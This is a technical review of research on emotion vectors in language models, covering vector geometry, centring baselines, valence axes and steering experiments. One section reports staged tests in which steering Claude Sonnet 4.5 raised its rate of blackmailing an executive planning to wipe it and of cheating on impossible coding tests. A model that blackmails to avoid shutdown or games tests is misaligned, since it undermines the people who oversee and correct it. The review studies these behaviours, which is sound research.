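Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude's emotion vectors on messages in which a user feels an emotion and messages in which the user does not feel it. In early layers, both kinds of message gave similar positive readings at the emotion word. In late layers, the reading stayed strongly positive for the affirmed emotion but dropped to near zero for the negated one. If Claude represented "not sad" as the opposite of "sad", a sentence such as "I'm not feeling sad" should give a negative reading on the sadness vector. Negating an emotion therefore cancels it without reversing it, which fits the ordinary difference between not being happy and being sad.

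The experiment measured only the reading for the negated emotion, so it does not show whether "not sad" raises the reading for happiness. The meaning of a zero reading is also uncertain. When Hollowell tried to match twelve emotional situations to the right vectors in Gemma 2 27B, the readings had large offsets that differed between vectors, and the right emotion never had the highest raw reading. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the twelve situations, the right emotion was always among the top fifteen. Hollowell introduced this correction only after the stricter test had failed, and treats the result as a clue. It suggests that neutral text may not give a reading of zero, so a reading near zero is not necessarily neutral. In the negation result, the drop from a strongly positive reading is more certain than the meaning of the near-zero reading.

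Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people. In late layers, each reference to a person raised the reading for that person's emotion, while the reading for the other emotion stayed low. The argument from economy favours opposite directions for features that are rarely active together. A story can contain a happy character and a sad one without strongly activating both vectors at the same token, so how often joy and sadness appear in the same text overstates how often they would interfere with each other. A single phrase that expresses mixed feelings would be a harder case.

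### The same arrangement in open models

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B at layer 31 of 46, again subtracting the average of the same 171 emotions and removing neutral components. This was the base model, which Google had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell generated 205,200 new ones with the same Claude model and prompt.

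| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base |
|---|---|---|
| First component, share of variance | 26% | 26.7% |
| Second component, share of variance | 15% | 13.4% |
| First component and human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Hollowell notes that the labels on some of Anthropic's figures give 27% and 14% instead. With only 45 rated emotions, the uncertainty range for Gemma's valence correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference between Gemma's correlation and Claude's could be due to chance. A model without assistant training has nearly the same valence axis, so the axis does not depend on training a model to behave like Claude.

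A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), compared the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, each with and without assistant training. Gemma 2 is a later generation than Gemma-2B, the subject of the 2024 dispute. The correlation between the first component and human valence was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models. Hollowell also tabulated the cosines between all pairs of emotions for each model and measured how well the tables agreed, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Agreement was between 0.992 and 0.996 in the nine comparisons between models that differed in size or training but not both.

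That level of agreement leaves little room for the joy–sadness cosine to vary between models. The variance of the emotion vectors in these models is equivalent to about seven or eight equally important directions. If all the vectors had the same length, the typical cosine between two emotions would be around 0.35 to 0.38 in size (1/√8 to 1/√7). With an agreement of 0.99, the cosine for a typical pair would then differ by only about 0.05 between models. Assistant training moved some emotions much more than others, so individual pairs could differ by more.

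Hollowell also rotated and rescaled one model's vectors to fit another's, using four fifths of the emotions, and tested the fit on the rest. When Hollowell fitted the smallest base model's vectors to the largest's, every held-out emotion landed closest to its own vector in the larger model. Rotating and rescaling preserve angles when going from the smaller model to the larger, so the successful fit means the two models arrange the emotions at nearly the same angles.

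These replications don't test the choice of centring, because PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean. The components are the same whether a researcher first subtracts the neutral-text vector, the average emotion vector or nothing from every emotion. The replications are good evidence for a valence axis and for the centred arrangement of emotions, but they would have succeeded equally well if joy and sadness were close together relative to neutral text.

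In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) removed neutral components from their emotion vectors but do not describe subtracting the average emotion. They still found valence on the first component, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two small open models. The missing subtraction could have made a large difference to the cosine if they had compared the joy and sadness vectors directly.

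van der Ben and colleagues also found that the layer matters. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation with valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. The overall arrangement of emotions hardly changed between layers, so they conclude that the model still represented valence after the drop. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was close to zero in the first half of the network and rose sharply in the second.

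The direction of the valence axis was also unstable across layers. In Apertus-8B, with stories the model had written itself, the absolute cosine between the axes from any two layers never exceeded 0.49. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be noise. They used nine stories per emotion, while Anthropic used 1,200, and the experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues described in the opening section showed that vectors from eight stories can be very unstable.

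### How much comes from the words in the stories

Claude wrote the stories for both Anthropic's study and Hollowell's replications, so the negative cosine could mostly reflect the different words Claude uses for happy and sad characters rather than how a model understands emotions. To measure the words' contribution, Hollowell averaged each story's token embeddings without running any of the model's layers. This average reflects which words occur, but not their context or order.

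Much of the arrangement was already present in the embeddings. The first component had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, and the table of cosines between emotions had an agreement of 0.88 with the later one. The second component's correlation with arousal, however, was only 0.18 in the embeddings, compared with 0.67 at layer 31.

Hollowell found further evidence in word counts. With the 100 topics split into two halves, word counts alone matched an emotion's stories in one half to its stories in the other about 88% of the time. Removing the names of the emotions made no difference.

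This helps explain how the cosine can be negative even though opposites appear in similar contexts. The words "joy" and "sadness" can appear in many of the same sentences, but a story about a happy person contains different verbs from a story about a sad one, as in Scheible and colleagues' example of smiling and crying men. Averaging over stories captures these differences, and subtracting the average emotion vector removes much of what the two sets of stories share. The angle between the vectors for the two words can therefore differ from the angle between the vectors for the two concepts, even in the same model.

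However, the vectors respond to earlier context as well as to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed in one word, describing things lately as either "really hard" or "really good". The next sentence, about the party, was identical in both. In late layers, the reading for happiness stayed higher throughout that sentence in the "good" version, so the model carried the couple's situation forward into neutral words.

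Hollowell also tested the vectors on text that Claude had not written for the purpose. He measured the correlation between each pair of emotions' readings across about 830,000 tokens from web documents, conversations and other sources. These correlations matched the cosines between the vectors well (0.91), so emotions with negative cosines tended to be anti-correlated in natural text. But some of this agreement is mathematically necessary. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two readings would equal the cosine between their vectors, whatever the vectors represented.

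### Valence, arousal and the shape of the space

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different baseline, neutral text. They used 211,225 texts from GoEmotions, which has labels for 27 emotions and a neutral class, and kept those with a single label. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took the activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the neutral average from the average for each emotion. They then centred the resulting vectors and ran PCA. Centring cancels the neutral average, so their map of emotions would be the same if they had not subtracted it.

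To draw the map, Sun and colleagues asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion, then found the combinations of principal components that best predicted the ratings. On the resulting plane, joy and gratitude lay opposite sadness and grief along the valence axis, and the emotions formed a rough circle. Their distances from its centre varied by about a third of the average distance. Sun and colleagues note that some circularity is expected because valence and arousal ratings also follow a circle. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones gave nearly the same valence direction at every layer, with absolute cosines above 0.9 between the two directions. Results were similar in two other open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

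The positions of two emotions on such a plane do not determine their cosine in the full space. In Claude, the first two components account for 41% of the variance, so the other 59% lies outside their plane. Two emotions can be on opposite sides of the circle and still have a cosine near zero if their parts outside the plane are similar enough.

The choice of emotions can also change which component tracks arousal, while valence is a stable feature of these spaces. In Sun and colleagues' study, a single component was enough to capture valence, with a correlation of up to 0.89, but the best single component for arousal reached only 0.54. Hollowell traced the apparent conflict with the 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B to the number of emotions. When he repeated the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43.

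Emotions may also lie along a curve. Hollowell, Choi and Weber (2026) found a parabola in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in which emotions with stronger valence, whether positive or negative, also have higher arousal. The effect was small, and the space was almost flat. Hollowell found a weaker version in Gemma-2-27B, with a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of valence and the second component.

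A curve of this kind would make joy and sadness less than exactly opposite. Suppose sadness, calm and joy have valences of −1, 0 and 1, and a second coordinate equals the square of the valence. The points are then (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting their mean gives (−1, 0.33), (0, −0.67) and (1, 0.33), so the cosine between joy and sadness is −0.8, whereas on a straight line it would be −1. The curve also moves calm off the line between joy and sadness, as it must by the earlier argument about three or more values.

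### Sentiment directions and emotion vectors

Research on positive and negative feeling in language models began with single directions. In 2017, researchers found one "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the next byte of text. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in transformers and showed that changing activations along it changes the model's output. They also found that models partly store the sentiment of a passage at uninformative tokens such as punctuation and names.

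A sentiment direction is a contrast between positive and negative texts, so, as with joy minus sadness, we can't determine the angle between the vectors for its two sides from it alone. But we can use it to independently check the valence axis of a set of emotion vectors.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, at layers 14 and 18. They computed vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, comparing each with the average of the other seven. To get a valence direction, they subtracted the average of the sadness, anger, fear and disgust vectors from the average of the joy, love, excitement and gratitude vectors. The table gives the cosine between this direction and a sentiment direction computed from labelled film reviews or tweets.

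| Model | Sentiment texts | Raw emotion vectors | Neutral component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The raw emotion vectors contain information about sentiment, even though valence and sentiment look almost unrelated in the first row, where the angle between them is 88 degrees. The space spanned by the eight raw vectors contains 50% of the squared length of that sentiment direction, compared with about 1% for a random space of the same size. A single component, which accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text at the chosen layers, obscured the relationship. When Khan and colleagues removed only that component, the angle fell to 53 degrees.

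The same effect could change the angle between joy and sadness. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *u* is unrelated to emotion and *v* represents valence. Suppose that, after centring, joy is 3*u* + *v* and sadness is 2*u* − *v*, perhaps because the texts for both emotions differ in length from the texts for other emotions. Their cosine is 0.71, and removing *u* changes it to −1. If sadness were −2*u* − *v* instead, the cosine would be −0.99 before removing *u*, but most of this opposition would come from *u*. A cosine between emotion vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much directions like *u* contribute to each vector.

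The problem appears to be less severe in larger models. In Gemma 2 27B, removing the neutral components reduced the variance of the emotion vectors by 18% and raised the correlation with human valence only from 0.68 to 0.72.

### The measured cosines and the effect of centring

The table below lists each cosine with its comparison class. The values from Park and from Scherbakov and colleagues come from earlier sections.

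| Source | Model | Comparison class | Vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Gemma-2B, unembedding vectors | Average token, then whitening | Joy, sadness | 0.22 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds depth | Average of 171 emotions | Joy, sadness | Negative |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Concept–antagonist vectors | The opposite alone | Any concept, its antagonist | −1 by construction |
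| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B base, layer 31 | Average of 171 emotions | Joyful, happy | 0.98 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B base, layer 31 | Average of 171 emotions | Afraid, scared | 0.99 |

The positive value in Gemma-2B and the negative one in Claude do not contradict each other. Park subtracted the average token, which left in both vectors whatever emotion words have in common, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average emotion. The models and kinds of vector also differ, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between the two values is due to centring.

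A simple formula shows what would have to be known. Suppose that the centred vectors for joy and sadness have length 1 and a cosine of −0.4, close to the rough estimate for Claude. Let the average emotion differ from neutral text by a vector of length *k*, at right angles to both. Measured against neutral text, the cosine is then

(*k*² − 0.4) / (*k*² + 1)

| Length *k* of the shared part | Cosine between joy and sadness |
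|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.86 |

The cosine stays negative only if the part that emotions share is less than about two-thirds as long as the part specific to each. Without any subtraction, the shared part also includes everything that emotional stories have in common with other text, so even opposed emotions could have a cosine near 0.9.

The balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions on the list probably matters less. Hollowell had human ratings for 161 of the emotions on Anthropic's list, and 101 of those were rated unpleasant. A list with that balance would change the cosine between joy and sadness after centring in the earlier example from −0.50 to −0.47.

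Hollowell and Khan et al. each compare raw vectors with cleaned ones, but both kinds already have the average emotion subtracted, so these comparisons do not answer the question about *k*. The comparisons across models, layers and story collections do not answer it either, because they measure the centred arrangement or correlations that centring leaves unchanged. A direct test would use the same activations to compute the joy and sadness vectors, and report the cosine between them, relative to each of three baselines: neutral text, all other emotions, and a balanced selection of emotions.

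## What a right angle between joy and sadness would imply

Even if a careful measurement put joy and sadness at exactly a right angle, that would not by itself imply that the model represents them as independent, that subtracting sadness cannot make a text happier, or that changing one emotion leaves the other alone.

### Orthogonal vectors with correlated activations

Whether joy and sadness occur together in text depends on how activations vary from one text to the next, not on the angle between their vectors. Suppose a model has two dimensions, one for joy and one for sadness, and every text is either joyful, at (1, 0), or sad, at (0, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, but each text's joy value determines its sadness value, and the correlation between the two values across texts is −1.

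Neutral texts at (0, 0) weaken this correlation without changing the angle. If a share *p* of all texts is joyful and an equal share is sad, the correlation is −*p*/(1 − *p*), which is −0.5 when joyful, sad and neutral texts are equally common.

In general, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the joy and sadness vectors and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance between the two readings is

Cov(*w*₁ · *x*, *w*₂ · *x*) = *w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂

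Only when activations vary equally in every direction does the angle alone settle the result. In other cases the data matter too.

A second version of the formula separates the two influences. Suppose that a text contains an amount *a* of joy and an amount *b* of sadness, so its activation is *a* times the joy vector plus *b* times the sadness vector. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, the covariance between the readings is

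(1 + *c*²) Cov(*a*, *b*) + *c* (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*))

At a right angle, *c* is zero and only Cov(*a*, *b*) remains. Each reading then equals the amount of its own emotion, so the readings have the same correlation as the amounts. At any other angle, each reading also depends on the amount of the other emotion.

The table shows the correlation between the readings when *a* and *b* have equal variances. The last column uses the correlation of −0.47 that Russell and Carroll's two questions produce when happiness and sadness are opposite ends of a single scale.

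| Cosine between the vectors | Amounts uncorrelated | Amounts from a single scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| −0.4 | −0.69 | −0.87 |

In the top right cell, joy and sadness exclude each other completely, but their readings look almost unrelated. In the bottom left cell, the amounts are unrelated, but the readings look strongly opposed. The readings can be taken at face value only when the two directions are at a right angle. That is a practical advantage, but it is not evidence about whether the emotions are independent.

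### What subtracting sadness does to joy

Critics argued in 2024 that a transformation that makes opposites orthogonal also makes it impossible to steer in both directions. The softmax shows how much of this is right. Suppose the next word is sad with probability 0.5, joyful with probability 0.1 and something else with probability 0.4. Subtracting enough of the sadness vector to lower the logits of the sad words by 2 multiplies their weight by *e*⁻², or about 0.135.

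If the sadness vector is orthogonal to the joyful words and to all the others, their logits stay the same. The weights are then 0.068 for the sad words, 0.1 for the joyful words and 0.4 for the others, and dividing by their sum of 0.568 gives the joyful words a probability of 0.18. The joyful words gain only their proportional share of the probability that the sad words lose, and are still a quarter as likely as the others. If joy is instead exactly opposite to sadness, the logit of the joyful words rises by 2, which raises their weight to 0.74 and their probability to 0.61.

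| Intervention | Sad | Joyful | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Subtract sadness, orthogonal to joy | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Subtract sadness, opposite to joy | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Add joy minus sadness, orthogonal | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Subtract joy minus sadness, orthogonal | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

In the orthogonal case, subtracting more sadness hardly increases joy. Even if the sad words disappeared, joy could not exceed 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2.

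If joy and sadness are at right angles, subtracting sadness can't substitute for adding joy, but the last two rows show that steering both ways is still possible. Adding the contrast direction, joy minus sadness, raises the logits of the joyful words by 2 and lowers those of the sad words by 2, and subtracting it does the reverse. This requires a longer vector, because the difference between two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either. If the step is kept to the length of the original subtraction of sadness, joy reaches 0.44 instead of 0.61.

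At an intermediate angle, with a cosine of −0.4 between the sadness vector and equally long vectors for the joyful words, the same subtraction raises the probability of joy to 0.32. For Gemma-2B, the earlier estimate from Park's numbers put joyful words at about 0.2 on a scale where sad words score 1. Subtracting sadness would therefore lower the logit of joy by 0.4. The probability of joy would still rise slightly, to 0.13, but proportionally less than that of the other words.

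The result also depends on what the other words are. Suppose the right angle comes from a shared emotional part that balances the opposed valences, with joyful words at (1, 1), sad words at (−1, 1) and other emotion words at (0, 1). Subtracting the sadness vector (−1, 1) changes the logits of joyful, sad and other emotion words by 0, −2 and −1. If all the "other" words are emotion words, the probability of joy reaches 0.32, because those words lose probability too. If they are words like "table", at (0, 0), it stays at 0.18.

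All of this applies to the last layer, where a dot product with a word's vector gives the change in that word's logit. A right angle between two vectors in a middle layer has no such direct effect on the logits, because later layers can transform both vectors.

### Where a subtraction leads

If a sadness vector is the average sad activation minus the average activation of a comparison class, subtracting the vector once from the average sad activation gives the comparison class's average.

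In the example from the section on probes, joyful text was *e* + *v* + *j* and sad text was *e* − *v* + *s*, where *e* is what emotions share, *v* is valence, and *j* and *s* are specific to joy and sadness. The table shows the result of subtracting the sadness vector from an average sad text once, then twice.

| Comparison class | After one subtraction | After two | Cosine with joyful text after two |
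|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0 (neutral) | −*e* + *v* − *s* | 0 |
| Many other emotions | *e* (the average emotion) | *e* + *v* − *s* | 0.67 |
| Joy alone | *e* + *v* + *j* (joyful) | *e* + 3*v* + 2*j* − *s* | 0.89 |

Subtracting sadness can thus make the same model produce neutral, vaguely emotional or joyful text. When neutral text is the comparison class, subtracting sadness a second time leaves positive valence and a negative amount of emotion in general. No text in the example has that combination, so the later layers would receive an activation unlike any in training, and the model could plausibly produce degraded text.

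### Experiments that steer in both directions

Sun and colleagues ran the clearest test of two-way steering. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the valence axis they had fitted to 27 emotions, adding the axis to the activations at every layer and token. They used 130 open-ended prompts without emotional language, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. A separate model trained to judge emotional tone scored the output from 1 to 5. The average valence was 3.05 without steering. At full strength, positive steering raised it by 0.75 and negative steering lowered it by 0.73.

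This is strong evidence that a model can have a usable direction between positive and negative emotion. But finding a usable contrast direction does not establish the angle between the joy and sadness vectors.

Khan and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models with the joy and sadness vectors separately while the models labeled tweets as positive or negative. In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding the joy vector instead of subtracting it multiplied the odds of "positive" against "negative" by about 8.5, while doing the same with sadness divided them by about 5 (half the difference in log-odds was 1.07 for joy and −0.82 for sadness). These figures are for vectors with the neutral component removed. When they left that component in, even their valence direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions.

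Because the measure combines adding and subtracting, it does not show what subtracting sadness does on its own. Using only two labels is also a problem. In the softmax example, subtracting sadness raises the log-odds of joyful against sad words by 2 if the vectors are orthogonal and by 4 if they are opposite. Both would look like successful steering towards joy, even though joyful words become no more likely relative to neutral words in the orthogonal case.

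*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. In Qwen3-VL, which processes images and text, adding an emotion vector raised that emotion's log-probability by 4.96 and lowered those of competing emotions by 1.43 on average. The vector could be suppressing the competing emotions, or it could be raising only its own emotion's logit. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the second explanation would produce both changes if that emotion started at a probability of about 0.5%.

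Subtracting the vector reversed the pattern, which may be more informative. Removing an emotion with a probability of only 0.5% frees almost no probability for the others, so a large rise in their log-probabilities would have to come from the vectors themselves. But if the emotion was likely to begin with, normalisation could again explain the rise. The average over competing emotions also doesn't show whether subtracting sadness favours happiness more than other emotions, such as anger or surprise.

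### Minus calm and plus desperate

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted one emotion vector at a time from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and observed its behaviour. In one staged scenario, Claude plays an assistant that reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair. In another, Claude has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can satisfy, and the researchers count how often it cheats. The strengths below are fractions of the typical activation length.

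| Steering | Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Cheating on code, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | 72% | About 70% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | About 65% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | About 10% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | About 5% |

By these rates, subtracting "calm" is almost the same as adding "desperate", but the resulting text is different. In one coding task, adding "desperate" made Claude cheat with no visible emotion, while subtracting "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Two interventions can have the same effect on one measure without being equivalent.

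Subtracting an emotion did not always produce its ordinary opposite either. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely. Adding "loving" made it encourage the belief, while subtracting "loving" made it disagree more bluntly, showing a lack of warmth rather than hatred. Subtracting "nervous" did produce something close to an opposite, since Claude became confident and expressed few moral reservations about blackmail.

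Happiness and sadness behaved least like opposites. Adding either the happy or the sad vector made blackmail less likely. If the two vectors were exact opposites and their effects were proportional to step size, one would raise the rate and the other would lower it. But the effects need not be proportional. With the angry vector, the blackmail rate rose up to a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, partly because a very angry Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage.

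Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with vectors computed against neutral text. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. At a strength of 0.3, adding the joy vector raised this to 95.5%, and the sadness vector raised it to 98.5%. Random directions, tested as a control, had almost no effect on refusal, so general disruption of the model is an unlikely explanation. Both vectors may raise refusal because vectors measured against neutral text share a component for emotion in general, which affects refusal whether the emotion is positive or negative.

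These results concern blackmail and refusal, and neither behaviour is the opposite of happiness or sadness. To test whether subtracting the sadness direction produces joy, an experiment would have to subtract that direction alone and count joyful, neutral and incoherent outputs separately.

### Asymmetry between positive and negative valence

Adding a contrast direction can have a very different effect from subtracting it, even though the two are exact opposites by definition. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct between joy and anger. Their steering direction was the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two emotions apart, and they reversed its sign to steer towards anger instead of joy. The prompt was "Write one sentence." Three people rated the tone and coherence of each sentence from 1 to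 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards joy, via neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, via neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering towards joy produced cheerful, mostly fluent sentences, while steering towards anger produced garbled text in which fewer than half the words were recognisable, and about 40% of those were swear words. The two steering vectors had a cosine of −1 and the steps were the same size, so the difference must come from how the model processes the resulting representations.

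Choi and Weber suggest two explanations. Emotions may lie along a curve, so a straight step towards anger ends far from any activation the model normally produces. Training the model to be a pleasant assistant may also have made it less able to write coherently at the negative end. To test the first explanation, they combined a step from the starting emotion to neutral with a step from neutral to the target. This raised the share of recognisable words in the angry sentences from 46% to 53% but did not make them more coherent.

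Going from anger to joy through neutral can give a different result from going directly only because these vectors are classifier weights. If they were differences of means, (neutral − anger) + (joy − neutral) would equal joy − anger, so both routes would give the same vector.

The experiment used only 20 sentences per condition, all steered at one strength, and its negative emotion was anger, which is more intense than sadness and more closely associated with swearing. Joy and anger also differ in more than valence, so the result may not carry over to joy and sadness.

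Sun and colleagues' experiments point to a similar problem. The nearly symmetrical changes in valence, +0.75 and −0.73, come from the highest steering strength. At that strength, 84 to 94% of the output under negative valence in their refusal tests was out-of-distribution, meaning that steering had pushed the model outside its normal range of text. For arousal, the figure was 29 to 71%. Up to a strength of 0.2, it was below 2% in every direction.

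They also translated steered activations from before the last layer into likely next words. Positive valence favoured words such as "nice" and "sounds", while negative valence favoured fragments of error messages from computer code. A symmetrical score for emotional tone can therefore hide a difference in what the model writes.

Arousal scores also suggest that positive and negative valence are not exact opposites. Steering towards positive valence raised the arousal score by 0.49, and steering towards negative valence raised it by 0.22. If the two lay on a straight line through neutral, reversing the direction should also reverse the change in arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to language itself, since people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

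Small steps provide less evidence of asymmetry. Khan and colleagues changed activations by at most 5% of their length. Joy had a larger effect than sadness in their 3-billion-parameter model, but in the 0.5-billion-parameter model the effects were almost equal in size, at 0.37 and −0.40.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Removing one of two orthogonal directions from an activation leaves the reading on the other unchanged. If *v* has length 1, removing it turns the activation *x* into *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*. For a direction *r* at a right angle to *v*, the new reading is

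*r* · *x* − (*v* · *x*)(*r* · *v*) = *r* · *x*

If joy and sadness are at right angles, removing sadness leaves the joy reading unchanged, but only in the layer where the removal takes place. Suppose the two directions stay perpendicular in every layer, and a later layer subtracts half the sadness reading from the joy reading. A text with (joy, sadness) readings of (1, 1) then moves to (0.5, 1). If someone removes sadness first, the text is at (1, 0) and stays there, so its final joy reading is 1 instead of 0.5.

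*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of coupling between two directions that control whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The first was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers trained the second to control refusal while staying exactly orthogonal to the first. They removed each direction while the model processed 128 harmful instructions, and tracked the cosine between the activations and the other direction. In the later layers, removing either direction weakened the other.

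Using cosines makes this result more convincing. Removing a component shortens the activation, which by itself would slightly raise the size of its cosine with any direction orthogonal to that component. The observed weakening must therefore come from the model's later computations.

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer under study. They added this requirement to the training objective and found several directions that barely affected one another but still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once weakened refusal further, and removing four or more weakened it more than removing the original difference of means did. This suggests that the directions belong to partly separate mechanisms.

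A similar test for emotions would remove the joy vector in an early layer and check whether the sadness reading changes in later layers. Joy and sadness might or might not pass. Both directions in the first experiment controlled the same behaviour, so there was more reason to expect coupling than between unrelated concepts.

The angles can also change between layers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the average cosine between 20 emotion vectors in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.36 halfway through, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. The paper's steering tests add an emotion vector at every layer, so the angle between two emotions at any single layer is a poor guide to their combined effect.

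Nearly orthogonal vectors can even have similar effects. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compares emotion vectors computed from images with vectors for the same emotions computed from text. The cosine between the image and text vectors for the same emotion was about 0.2 to 0.3, close to the 0.22 that Park found between joy and sadness, yet both vectors steered the model's interpretation of images in similar ways. A plausible explanation is that the two vectors share a small component that the later layers use, while the rest of each vector has little influence on the answer.

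By the same reasoning, orthogonal vectors can act as opposites. Suppose joy is (1, 1) and sadness is (−1, 1), where the first number is valence, and later layers respond only to valence. Adding joy then has the same effect as subtracting sadness, because both raise valence by 1.
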